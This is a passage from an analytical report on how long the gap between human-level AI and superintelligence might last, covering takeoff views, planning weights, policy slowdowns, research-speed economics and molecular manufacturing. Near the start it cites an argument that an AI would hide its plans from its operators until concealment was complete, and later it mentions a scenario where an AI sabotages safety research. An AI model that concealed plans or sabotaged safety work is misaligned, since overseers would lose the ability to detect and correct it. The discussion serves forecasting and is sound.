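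He also thinks gradual improvements in AI will have sudden effects because of how the outside world works. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. An AI that can hide only 95% of a plan from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide all of it before acting. For both reasons, Yudkowsky expects the world economy to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends.

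This view implies that AI has limited economic effects before the jump. The evidence since 2021 goes against that, because AI capabilities and revenue have risen together. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead find that annual revenue at the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a smooth trend so far doesn't rule out a later jump. Yudkowsky's own example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go with few new ideas. The evidence against his view would be much stronger if AI did most AI research for two or three years, with large effects on the economy, and still fell well short of superintelligence.

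Christiano expects growth to speed up quickly but without a sudden jump. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, far above today's few percent, so it would be obvious. He expects this mainly because many developers are competing to build useful AI. Before any of them could build a system that transforms the world, somebody would probably have built and sold a slightly worse one that already had a large effect. He thinks the change from chimpanzees to humans is a poor guide to AI progress, because evolution did not select chimpanzees or early humans for their ability to change the world, whereas AI developers aim for usefulness all along.

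The clearest evidence against Christiano's view would be a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it, but by then it would be too late to plan. An earlier sign would be a system that far outperformed its rivals at many kinds of work without any close predecessor. Even if he is right, a continuous climb may leave little time. In *AI 2027*, the climb is continuous but takes only about a year, as AI speeds up research 5-fold, then 25-fold, then 250-fold. A continuous climb does give warning, since people can see weaker systems cause trouble before stronger ones arrive.

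Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study AI's effects on society, expect change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, each of which has its own speed limit. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. A hospital can't safely hand decisions to an AI, however capable, until it has evidence that the AI is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, and when they restated their argument in a guide later in 2025, they stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable.

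The interval could be short even if AI spreads slowly. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. But his median estimate of the wait for AI that outclasses the top geniuses is only four years, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive while human-level AI is still spreading.

The slow-spread view implies a long interval only if AI also needs practical experience to become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true of many kinds of work, because much of the relevant knowledge is unwritten and exists only in practice. An AI can play millions of games of Go against itself, but it can't run a million hospitals to find out which methods work. If they are right, slow adoption delays superintelligence as well as its effects.

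AI that became expert at such work without long experience of it would be strong evidence against them. So would hospitals, courts and factories handing over important decisions within a year or two of getting capable systems. There is already a hint of the first in preliminary results that Halstead reports from a group called P-Zero Research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tests of research taste, a skill that people usually acquire through years of practice. However, the tests covered only tasks with answers that can be checked, where AI tends to do best. In a joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they doubt that it will arrive soon.

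### From views to weights

A planner can turn these views into weights by estimating how plausible each view is and how likely each length would be if that view were true. Multiplying the two estimates for each view, then adding the results across views, gives a weight for each length. The figures below are illustrative, and a reader who finds one view more convincing can change them.

| View | Chance that it is right | Under 1 year | 1 to 10 years | Over 10 years |
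|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt jump | 15% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Continuous climb | 60% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Slow spread | 25% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Weighted total | | 31.5% | 45% | 23.5% |

The short case, for example, gets 0.15 × 90% from the jump and 0.60 × 30% from the climb, for a total of 31.5%. The totals are close to Lifland's odds and those on Metaculus, partly because the 30% in the climb row is Lifland's figure for a gap of under a year. The abrupt jump gets the lowest chance because AI has improved fairly steadily so far, and because each new generation has to be built and trained, which makes an interval of hours or days unlikely.

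In the table, the long case depends much more on a single view than the short case does. More than half of the short case's weight comes from the continuous climb, so someone who rejects Yudkowsky's view and scales up the other two would still give the short case 21%. Without slow spread, the long case falls from 23.5% to 8%. So evidence about whether AI can become expert without long practical experience should change a plan more than evidence about sudden jumps.

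The weights should also change with time. If superintelligence has not arrived a year after AI becomes able to do most researchers' work, the short case is ruled out. The weight on the medium case then rises to 66% and the weight on the long case to 34%.

A planner may have good reasons not to divide effort in proportion to these probabilities. Lifland finds slow takeoffs plausible but less pressing, because they leave people time to deal with problems later. That is a reasonable argument for postponing work that can wait, but not for neglecting an institution that takes ten years to build.

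### Whether policy can lengthen the interval

Besides predicting the length of the interval, governments and AI companies might be able to change it. The main reason to want a longer one is that people can't think or negotiate ten times faster when technology moves ten times faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the century after 1925 packed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

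In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to gain "an extra year or two". His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also supported a slower pace. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reported that a group including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist asked for ways to pause or slow the automation of AI research. They warned that once an intelligence explosion had begun, there could be little time to act.

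An extra year or two could triple a one-year interval but would hardly affect a twenty-year one. Delaying the first AI that can do most researchers' work would give the world longer to prepare, but it wouldn't lengthen the interval. To do that, developers would have to slow down after that AI arrives, when the commercial and military reasons to continue will probably be strongest.

The AI Futures Project has tried to work out what a slowdown would involve. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in the better one a committee of officials and company leaders votes to slow down after the AI shows signs of sabotaging safety research. The pause lasts a few months, because China is close behind. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues tried to write a version with a longer and safer pause, but could not make the international politics seem realistic. Before they released their next scenario, *AI 2040: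 Plan A*, in July 2026, he described it as a story in which the American government instead acts as they hope it will. He said the aim was to find out what rules an international agreement would need. Proposals for American regulation followed in August.

The most direct method is to limit the computing power available for developing AI. The limit has to cover the number of chips as well as their use. If companies kept buying chips during a pause, they could restart with much more computing power, and progress might then be faster than if they had never stopped.

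This risk is related to MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea that it might be better for an intelligence explosion to start earlier so that its peak is slower. Computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, so if AI became able to do research two years sooner, developers would have about a sixth as much computing power to run it on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a similar intuition that a late start could bring an extremely fast takeoff because so many chips would have accumulated. In his group's model, simulations with early starts tend to have faster takeoffs, but that is because AI is easy to improve in those simulations, which makes the start early and the takeoff fast. Choosing to start early would not make AI easier to improve. The more serious objection is that an early start leaves less time to prepare, and nobody could reverse it if the peak turned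 out to be fast anyway.

Any slowdown also faces the objection that *rivals will not slow down*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite an estimate that the best Chinese models are about four months behind the best American ones on the Epoch index, though they suspect the real gap is larger. If American companies stopped alone, they would lose their lead within months, and their rivals would then set the pace at the frontier. Gaining two years therefore requires an agreement with China. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance of a well-designed pause at 15% if the United States decided it wanted one now and opened negotiations. China has a reason to agree, because it is behind and would gain from almost any delay, and its leaders have said they worry about the risks of AI. But American specialists on China describe it as a very difficult negotiating partner.

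Supporters of an agreement reply that checking compliance may be easier than it looks. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cut up bombers in the open so that each could see the other had done it. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and the parties to an agreement could destroy or disconnect chips in equal numbers. This makes an agreement possible to enforce, but the governments would still have to want one. Visible accidents with weaker systems might persuade them, which is one reason why an agreement is more likely if progress is continuous.

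Someone could also *abuse the power to halt AI*. An official who can stop every company's training run could exempt a favoured company, or use the strongest existing system while barring everyone else from building a better one. Lifland accepts that even the better ending of *AI 2027* may leave power in very few hands. The danger is smaller if a halt requires several parties to agree, applies equally to government projects, and expires unless those parties renew it. But these safeguards also make a halt slower to impose and easier to block. A race can concentrate power too, because the winner may have a system that nobody else can match.

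Finally, *delay could lead to more deaths*. About 60 million people die every year, and advanced AI might find treatments that would save many of them. If a slowdown postponed all of those treatments by two years, millions more people could die. But under a limit on using AI to improve AI, existing systems could still work on medicine, and much of the remaining delay in developing treatments comes from experiments and trials that superintelligence might not shorten by much. The objection is stronger against a complete halt, particularly one that stops AI before it can do useful research.

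For now, planners should give a successful slowdown some weight without relying on it. If there were a 20% chance that policy would add at least a year to an interval otherwise shorter than a year, the illustrative weight on the short case would fall from 31.5% to about 25%, and the weight on the medium case would rise from 45% to about 51%.

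## Testing whether a technology fits into the interval

A five-year interval leaves time for some technologies and not for others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the best-known estimate for technology as a whole, that AI could produce a century of progress in a decade. Planners who accept this estimate still can't divide every lead time by ten, because AI would speed up mathematics far more than drug trials. It helps to check first whether the estimate holds on average, and then to work out each technology's lead time separately.

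### The arithmetic of a century in a decade

The estimate uses a formula that economists developed to explain long-run growth. It has the same form as the earlier one for AI software, but its exponents describe research in general:

pace of progress = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

The pace is the yearly growth in productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, and β for ideas getting harder to find. With these values, 100 times as much research effort raises the pace only about 30 times, and each doubling of technology cuts the pace to about a fifth for the same effort. Research effort worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, yet the pace stayed roughly the same.

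Dividing λ by β gives an r of about 0.31, far below the threshold of 1. Technology in general therefore doesn't speed itself up the way AI software might. For it to advance faster, research effort has to keep growing for some other reason, and AI could supply that growth.

With human research effort growing at its usual 4% a year, the formula gives productivity growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Over a century, that makes technology about 3.5 times better. To get the same improvement in ten years, productivity has to grow ten times as fast, which takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times as much effort. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow ten times as fast as it does now, by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. By the end of the decade, effort has to be about 620 times today's level.

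This calculation assumes that the first jump happens overnight. If effort rises steadily, most of the progress comes late in the decade, so the total increase in effort has to be larger. The yearly doubling that MacAskill and Moorhouse give multiplies effort by 1,000 over the decade, while solving the equation in continuous time gives a factor of about 2,700.

The supply of AI research effort could be far greater than any of these figures. In the conservative case, it grows fivefold a year. This assumes that companies can't make their training runs any larger, but that every year algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI doubles. Over a decade, effort would grow about ten million times. The paper later gives ten billion, which doesn't match that growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the fivefold growth would bring more than 300 years of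 progress in ten years, and the continuous version of the calculation gives about 280.

The formula may even understate how much AI would speed up research. Some economists attribute about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to a fall in their average ability as the profession has grown. Copies of an AI model would not get worse as their number rose, so their λ could be closer to 1.

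### Work that does not speed up with thought

Research also needs experiments, equipment, time to get results, and often permission. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls such limits "weak links". A desktop computer gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

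*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this by giving physical labour and equipment a 30% weight in research effort and assuming that they don't grow. The first jump in effort then has to be 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and effort has to grow by 57% a year afterwards. By the same method as before, the total increase is about 7,400-fold. This is within the 10,000-fold increase that MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for, and the increase in their conservative case is a thousand times larger than that.

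However, this version assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. It implies that a millionfold increase in thinking would multiply research effort by about 16,000 even with no new lab equipment, which is hard to believe for any field that depends on experiments.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes the opposite. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one only partly compensates for doing less of another. If AI became infinitely good at some of the tasks, they would cost nothing and a laboratory could spend its whole budget on the rest, but research would still speed up by only a limited amount. In his main example, the limit is a factor of 1 ÷ s², where s is the share of research spending that originally went to tasks AI can't speed up.

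The table below shows this ceiling for four values of s. The last column combines it with the β of 2.4, assuming that research reaches the ceiling on the first day of the decade and that total spending stays the same.

| Share of research spending that AI can't speed up | Highest possible pace | Progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 times today's | 114 years |
| 20% | 25 times | 71 years |
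| 30% | 11 times | 49 years |
| 50% | 4 times | 26 years |

Researchers' pay makes up about 70% of research spending, so the 30% row describes a world in which AI does everything that researchers do, infinitely well, but equipment and materials are no better than today's. A decade in that world would produce roughly 50 years of progress. For a decade to produce 100 years of progress, the slow share would have to fall to about an eighth. These results depend heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are, which nobody has measured well. With the milder bottlenecks that Benjamin Jones also considers, the pace in the 30% row rises to 37 times today's, and the decade's progress rises to 83 years.

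If there is a ceiling, the outcome depends on how many tasks remain slow, and the enormous surplus of AI effort in the conservative case makes no difference. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes a similar point, citing economists who found that automating most tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them.

Having to wait for one result before planning the next experiment could limit progress even more. MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a version of their formula in which extra researchers do the work that is easiest to do in parallel, leaving less and less for those who follow. In that version, ten million times as much effort raises the pace of progress only 13-fold. Because the pace reaches that level only at the end of the decade, the ten years would produce roughly 70 years of progress, even if ideas did not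 get harder to find. They admit that on these assumptions the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

Official procedures also take time. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A month is a short delay at today's pace of progress, but at ten times that pace, as much would happen in a month as now happens in most of a year.

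### How good the replies are

MacAskill and Moorhouse have three replies to the objection about experiments. The first is that overall progress depends on the average field, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. This is true if progress means knowledge, but less true if it means economic output, because people can't replace food or nursing with software. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if the work now done by software, about 2% of the American economy, became infinitely productive, output would rise by at most 2% on the assumptions they favour. If the same happened to all the mental work that accounts for a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%.

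An average across fields is little use to someone preparing for a particular technology. If mathematics advances by 300 years and medicine by 15, someone planning for longer lives needs the figure for medicine.

The second reply is that *AI would make better use of experiments*. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing which ones to run, reanalyse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies and governments would also have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories. This is the most convincing reply because it applies to the slow tasks themselves: simulation reduces the slow share, and more laboratories raise the ceiling. But the world would have to raise research spending nearly sixfold, from about 3% of the economy to about 17%, to get from half a century of progress to a full one in the 30% row, even if laboratories and their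 supplies cost no more as demand grew. Building the laboratories would also take time, unless robots did much of the work.

The third reply is that *AI researchers would have abilities that people lack*. They could be expert in many fields at once, and could work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. They might therefore make discoveries that no number of human researchers would make, which a formula based on human research can't account for. But even brilliant researchers would have to wait for the results of slow experiments, such as studies that follow mice into old age.

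Given these replies, several decades' worth of progress in one decade is quite likely once AI can do most researchers' work. A century's worth would be possible only if simulation, robots or new laboratories removed most of the physical limits, and the size of the AI workforce doesn't show whether they will.

Forecasts of economic growth differ much more widely. In the model that Jones and Tonetti fitted to the past record of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, but it would be close to 10% by 2040 if the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that economists and AI optimists disagree mostly about how seriously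 weak links limit growth. Even if growth were still 2%, a dangerous invention such as a new weapon could arrive.

### Working out one lead time

For a single technology, a planner can leave the average aside and divide the lead time into five stages:

- *Design* is everything people or AI can do on paper or on a computer.
- *Experiment* is physical testing, including the tests that fail.
- *Construction* is making the tools, factories and supplies that the technology needs.
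- *Approval* is getting permission to build, sell or use it.
- *Spread* is the time users take to buy it and learn to use it well.

A clinical trial could count as experiment or as approval. It doesn't matter which, as long as nobody counts it twice.

The planner estimates how long each stage would take today and how much faster it could go during the interval, and then adds up the results:

lead time in the interval = the sum, over all the stages, of (time needed today ÷ speed-up)

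Suppose a technology needs ten years of thinking and ten years of physical work. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the physical work twice as fast, the thinking takes 0.1 years and the physical work takes 5, for a total of 5.1 years. Making the thinking another ten times faster would save only about a month, while making the physical work three times as fast as today, instead of twice, would save 20 months.

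The speed-up of two for physical work is itself an average. The table below shows one way of reaching it, again with made-up figures.

| Stage | Time needed today | Speed-up | Time needed in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 years | 100 times | 0.1 years |
| Experiment | 4 years | 4 times | 1 year |
| Construction | 3 years | 1.5 times | 2 years |
| Approval | 1 year | none | 1 year |
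| Spread | 2 years | 2 times | 1 year |
| Total | 20 years | 3.9 times | 5.1 years |

The hardest part is estimating the speed-ups. A good way to start is to ask what would still take time if thinking were instant and free. Experiments would, and how long they take depends on how many rounds must run one after another and the length of each round. Ten six-month rounds take five years. If better planning reduces that to three rounds, they take 18 months. But if one test has to show that a material lasts two years in seawater, and nobody has a reliable way to speed up the wear, the stage will take at least two years.

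Existing projects give a rough guide to construction times. Power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years, not counting the wait for permits, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. How much AI speeds up a technology's approval and spread depends on what officials and customers choose to do. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that new ideas will still face barriers to their use, however many AI produces. Approval could even slow down if AI led to ten times as many applications and the regulator had no more staff to review them.

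The design stage may itself need splitting up, because AI may speed up some parts of it more than others. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, find that AI helps more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, which has few unexplained results to work from. It also helps more with design, as AlphaFold does, than with deciding which questions to ask. If AI made nine of the ten years of thinking go 100 times faster but the remaining year only twice as fast, design would take about seven months, compared with five weeks if all ten years went 100 times faster.

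Adding the stages can overstate the total because some can overlap. If the company in the table built its factory during testing and approval, the lead time would fall from 5.1 years to 3.1, but the company would lose the factory if the tests failed. If the experiments had to run at today's speed, however, the total would be 8.1 years.

A range like this is more useful than the single figure of 5.1. Under all of these assumptions, the technology fits into a twenty-year interval but not into one of under a year. Whether it fits into a five-year interval depends on the overlap and the experiments. With the illustrative weights from the last section, the chance that the technology arrives before superintelligence is between 23.5% and 68.5%. The lower figure is the weight on intervals of over ten years, and the upper figure adds the weight on intervals of one to ten years.

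The same calculation shows which early work saves the most time. Before the interval starts, completing one of the ten years of thinking shortens the lead time within the interval by less than four days. Completing a year of the construction early saves eight months, and getting the approval early saves a full year.

### Signs that a technology will come early

A technology is likely to arrive early in the interval if developers can do four things:

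- *They can simulate it.* If a computer can predict reliably whether a design will work, much of the experiment stage becomes design, which AI speeds up most.
- *They can test it cheaply and in parallel.* A thousand tests that each take a day can all be finished tomorrow, whereas ten that must follow one another and take a year each need a decade.
- *They can make it with existing equipment.* The construction stage then shrinks to ordering parts or renting time in a factory.
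- *They can use it without anyone's permission.* Approval then takes no time at all, though spread still might.

Software often passes all four tests. A program for breaking into computers runs on existing machines, its author can test thousands of versions at once, and criminals will use it without a licence. A particle accelerator fails at least three of the tests. Drugs fall in between. Chemists can simulate part of the work and test many compounds at once, but human trials take a long time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly predicts that mathematics and philosophy will advance very quickly, while AI scientists in other fields will soon be limited by their inability to handle physical objects.

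The four signs show how soon a technology could arrive, not how beneficial it is. A discovery could easily become a weapon before it becomes a medicine. Whoever makes the weapon can skip approval and most of the safety testing, and may need only one copy, which would remove the spread stage too. Charles Jones thinks weak links may bring dangers forward even as they delay benefits, because most links have to improve before the economy grows much faster, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking only one.

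### Common errors

The most common error is to treat proof that a technology is possible as evidence of when it will arrive. Physicists may be able to show that a machine would break no law of nature, and an AI may even design it in detail. That helps with the design stage, but we still wouldn't know how many tests the machine will need or whether anyone can make the parts. In the example above, having a perfect design on the first day would cut the lead time only from 5.1 years to 5.

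A related error is to estimate only the time until a technology is first demonstrated. Whether this matters depends on the estimate's purpose. One working weapon may be enough to change the balance of power, while a treatment for ageing hardly affects pensions until millions of people are taking it. An estimate should therefore specify which event it refers to.

Planners can also count the same speed-up twice. An expert who says that a technology is fifteen years away may already be assuming a lot of help from AI, so dividing that estimate by ten to account for AI could give a date that is much too early. It is safer to ask how long each stage would take with today's tools.

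People who are sceptical about AI tend to make the opposite mistake of *treating today's delays as fixed*. Many projects take years because nobody is willing to pay for speed, and some rules exist only because there has been no reason to change them. A government that believed a rival was ahead might waive permits and run every test at once. Estimates based on today's approval times will probably be too long for a technology that a government badly wants.

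## Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing means building objects by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. Its supporters expect it to lead to small, cheap factories that can make almost anything, including copies of themselves. Chemists have argued for decades about whether it can work. Planners can still estimate its lead time, because many slow experiments remain even if the supporters are right.

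### Two meanings of one word

The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for machines that would guide chemical reactions by positioning molecules. Others then applied it to almost any work on structures up to about 100 nanometres across. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, about the width of a few atoms.) Drexler therefore renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing", as he explains in an exchange of letters, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

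In the wider sense, nanotechnology is already a large industry. The mRNA vaccines against Covid travel through the body in fatty particles about 100 nanometres across, and chip makers print wires only a few dozen atoms wide. But none of these methods controls where each atom goes. The ingredients of a vaccine particle clump together by themselves, and no two particles are identical. The New Atlantis (2004) pointed out that American lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of Drexler's machines rather than products like stain-resistant trousers. Progress on vaccines or fabrics is weak evidence that Drexler's machines are closer.

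Drexler gave the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and collide at random, and the chemist chooses ingredients and conditions that make the right collisions likely. In *mechanosynthesis*, a machine holds a reactive molecule, presses it against a chosen spot on the workpiece until a bond forms, and pulls back. If the new bond holds and the bond to the tool breaks, the molecule stays on the workpiece. The push supplies energy that might otherwise come from heat. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, such a machine could form several kinds of bond by changing its tool tips, whereas the ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells, forms only one kind.

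In Drexler's factory, the smallest devices turn molecules into tiny parts, and conveyors carry the parts to successively larger devices that join them until the product is big enough to pick up. He expects it to be very productive because a moving part that is a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often, which raises output per kilogram of machinery by the same factor. *Nanosystems* projects over a million operations a second for each device, and a one-kilogram product in less than three hours. A factory could double its own capacity in about the same time. Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance* (2013) presents the goal to general readers as "atomically precise manufacturing". The early idea of microscopic robots copying themselves has largely been abandoned. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* notes that more recent studies favour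 desktop factories.

A molecular factory would need a vast number of devices, even if each one worked quickly. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one device placing two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would need 800 million years to assemble it. Assembling it in a day would take about 300 billion devices. The factory therefore has to build most of its own machinery, and almost all of that machinery has to work.

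### Smalley's objections and Drexler's answers

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in 2001 that machines for molecular manufacturing were physically impossible. Such a machine would have to control every atom near a reaction, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky to release the atoms they held.

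Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a whole molecule, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours without help. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted the point about enzymes but objected that they work in water, so they can't make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. To work without water, he argued, Drexler's machines would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. He also asked how a machine would detect a broken enzyme or correct a mistake.

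Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes or water. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping each reactive molecule away from everything except its target. He considered breakdowns and errors ordinary engineering problems, which factories solve with spare parts and computer control. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the positions, the molecules or the neighbouring atoms, or make something else.

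In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but not the desired one, which would require many atoms to move in a coordinated way. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the better argument about whether molecular assemblers would need "fingers" to control individual atoms. To support his claims about which reactions assemblers could carry out, he could cite calculations and comparisons with known chemistry, but no working system. Smalley had shown only that precise reactions would be difficult, not that they were impossible. Only experiments could determine how many of the reactions would work.

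### What the National Research Council could not predict

The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, and that a computer model can show whether a structure would be stable. But the tools for building such structures didn't exist, so even a stable one might be impossible to build.

The committee concluded that theorists could calculate the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such factories, but that nobody could reliably predict them or, as a result, how complex the products could be. It also concluded that nobody could say which line of research would work best. The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, published 54 years before the first satellite reached orbit, and with modern studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

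The committee gave only one rough date, and it was for chip making rather than molecular manufacturing. At the time, chip makers could print lines 90 nanometres wide. If they kept halving the width every five years, they would reach the scale of single atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046. The committee warned that they might have no reason to go that far, because silicon transistors stop working at that size. For molecular manufacturing, it recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experimental demonstrations.

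### Placing atoms with a microscope

Most of those demonstrations have used the scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface by holding a sharp tip so close that a tiny current crosses the gap. The tip can also move atoms. By 2004, Australian researchers had used the microscope to help place single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. But the atoms at the end of a metal tip vary, which makes the tip's chemistry hard to control.

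CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has inverted the arrangement. A flat silicon chip replaces the tip and is the workpiece, while tall molecules standing on the surface below are the tools. Chemists make these molecules in bulk with a known structure. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes tools that carry one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, about the smallest useful building block for carbon structures. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) shows how a tool can pull a single hydrogen atom off the chip.

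The next step was adding atoms, which Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They covered the chip with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to expose a reactive spot. They lined up a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms with that spot, switched off the voltage, and moved the chip and the tool closer together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each step they took an image to see whether the tool had changed. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they pulled the tool away, which broke its bond to the carbon and left the pair on the chip.

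A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes tests of the same carbon tool on bare silicon, where it often removed a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon. The researchers then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
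|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | −269°C | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared spot | −269°C | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | −269°C | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | −269°C | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair | −269°C | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | −269°C | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | −196°C | 100 of 100 |

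These results count against Smalley's broadest claim, because a simple push along one line, in a vacuum and without enzymes, can produce the intended reaction more than 90% of the time. They also partly support him, since the same push on an unprepared surface succeeded only about half the time. Drexler's advice to change the conditions or the molecules worked in both papers. But the list of reliable reactions is still very short and covers only a few elements.

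The structures are also tiny. The largest pattern that Cowie and colleagues report has 18 carbon atoms, arranged in an X, and Blue and colleagues removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence. All of this work comes from one company, which identifies the structures it makes mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations. Independent replication would therefore make the results much more convincing.

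Error rates are still far too high for a factory, even where the percentage of successes looks good. At 93% per step, the chance of 100 correct placements in a row is about one in a thousand. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts can't rule out a failure rate of 3%. A machine of 50 million carbon atoms would weigh only about a thousandth of a trillionth of a gram. Building it two atoms at a time would take 25 million steps, and an even chance of making no mistakes would require an error rate of about 1 in 36 million. Designers could relax that target by including spare parts or repairing mistakes. Blue and colleagues have already used a tool to pick up stray silicon atoms, which they call a preliminary form of error correction.

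The microscope is also slow. Each tool can deliver its carbon only once, and the operators stop to take a new image after every small movement. Such images usually take seconds to minutes, whereas Drexler's devices would complete an operation in a millionth of a second. Higher speed would require many machines that work without anyone inspecting each step.

### Building with DNA and proteins

Living cells contain machines that build with atomic precision. A bacterial ribosome adds roughly 15 to 20 amino acids a second to a growing protein and adds the wrong one perhaps once in several thousand. Its parts, about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA, can assemble themselves in a test tube. As a result, biology can make billions of copies of a machine at once.

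Engineers have used the same self-assembly for their own designs. In 2006, Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of virus DNA into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, using more than 200 short strands to hold the folds in place. He could control detail down to about six nanometres, which is far coarser than a single atom. In 2018, researchers in Munich built a DNA platform with a movable arm 25 nanometres long. A computer-controlled electric field could swing the arm to a chosen position within milliseconds, which is about a thousand times slower than Drexler's devices but much faster than a person operating a microscope.

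Proteins allow finer control, and AI has made them far easier to design. In 2025, David Baker's laboratory reported using AI to design enzymes from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction. The enzymes' measured structures matched the designs to within about a tenth of a nanometre. BindCraft, a design program published the same year, produced proteins that attach to chosen targets, with success rates from 10% to 100% depending on the target. Before such programs, researchers often had to test thousands of candidates. Drexler argued in 2024 that AI had removed an obstacle to progress towards nanotechnology.

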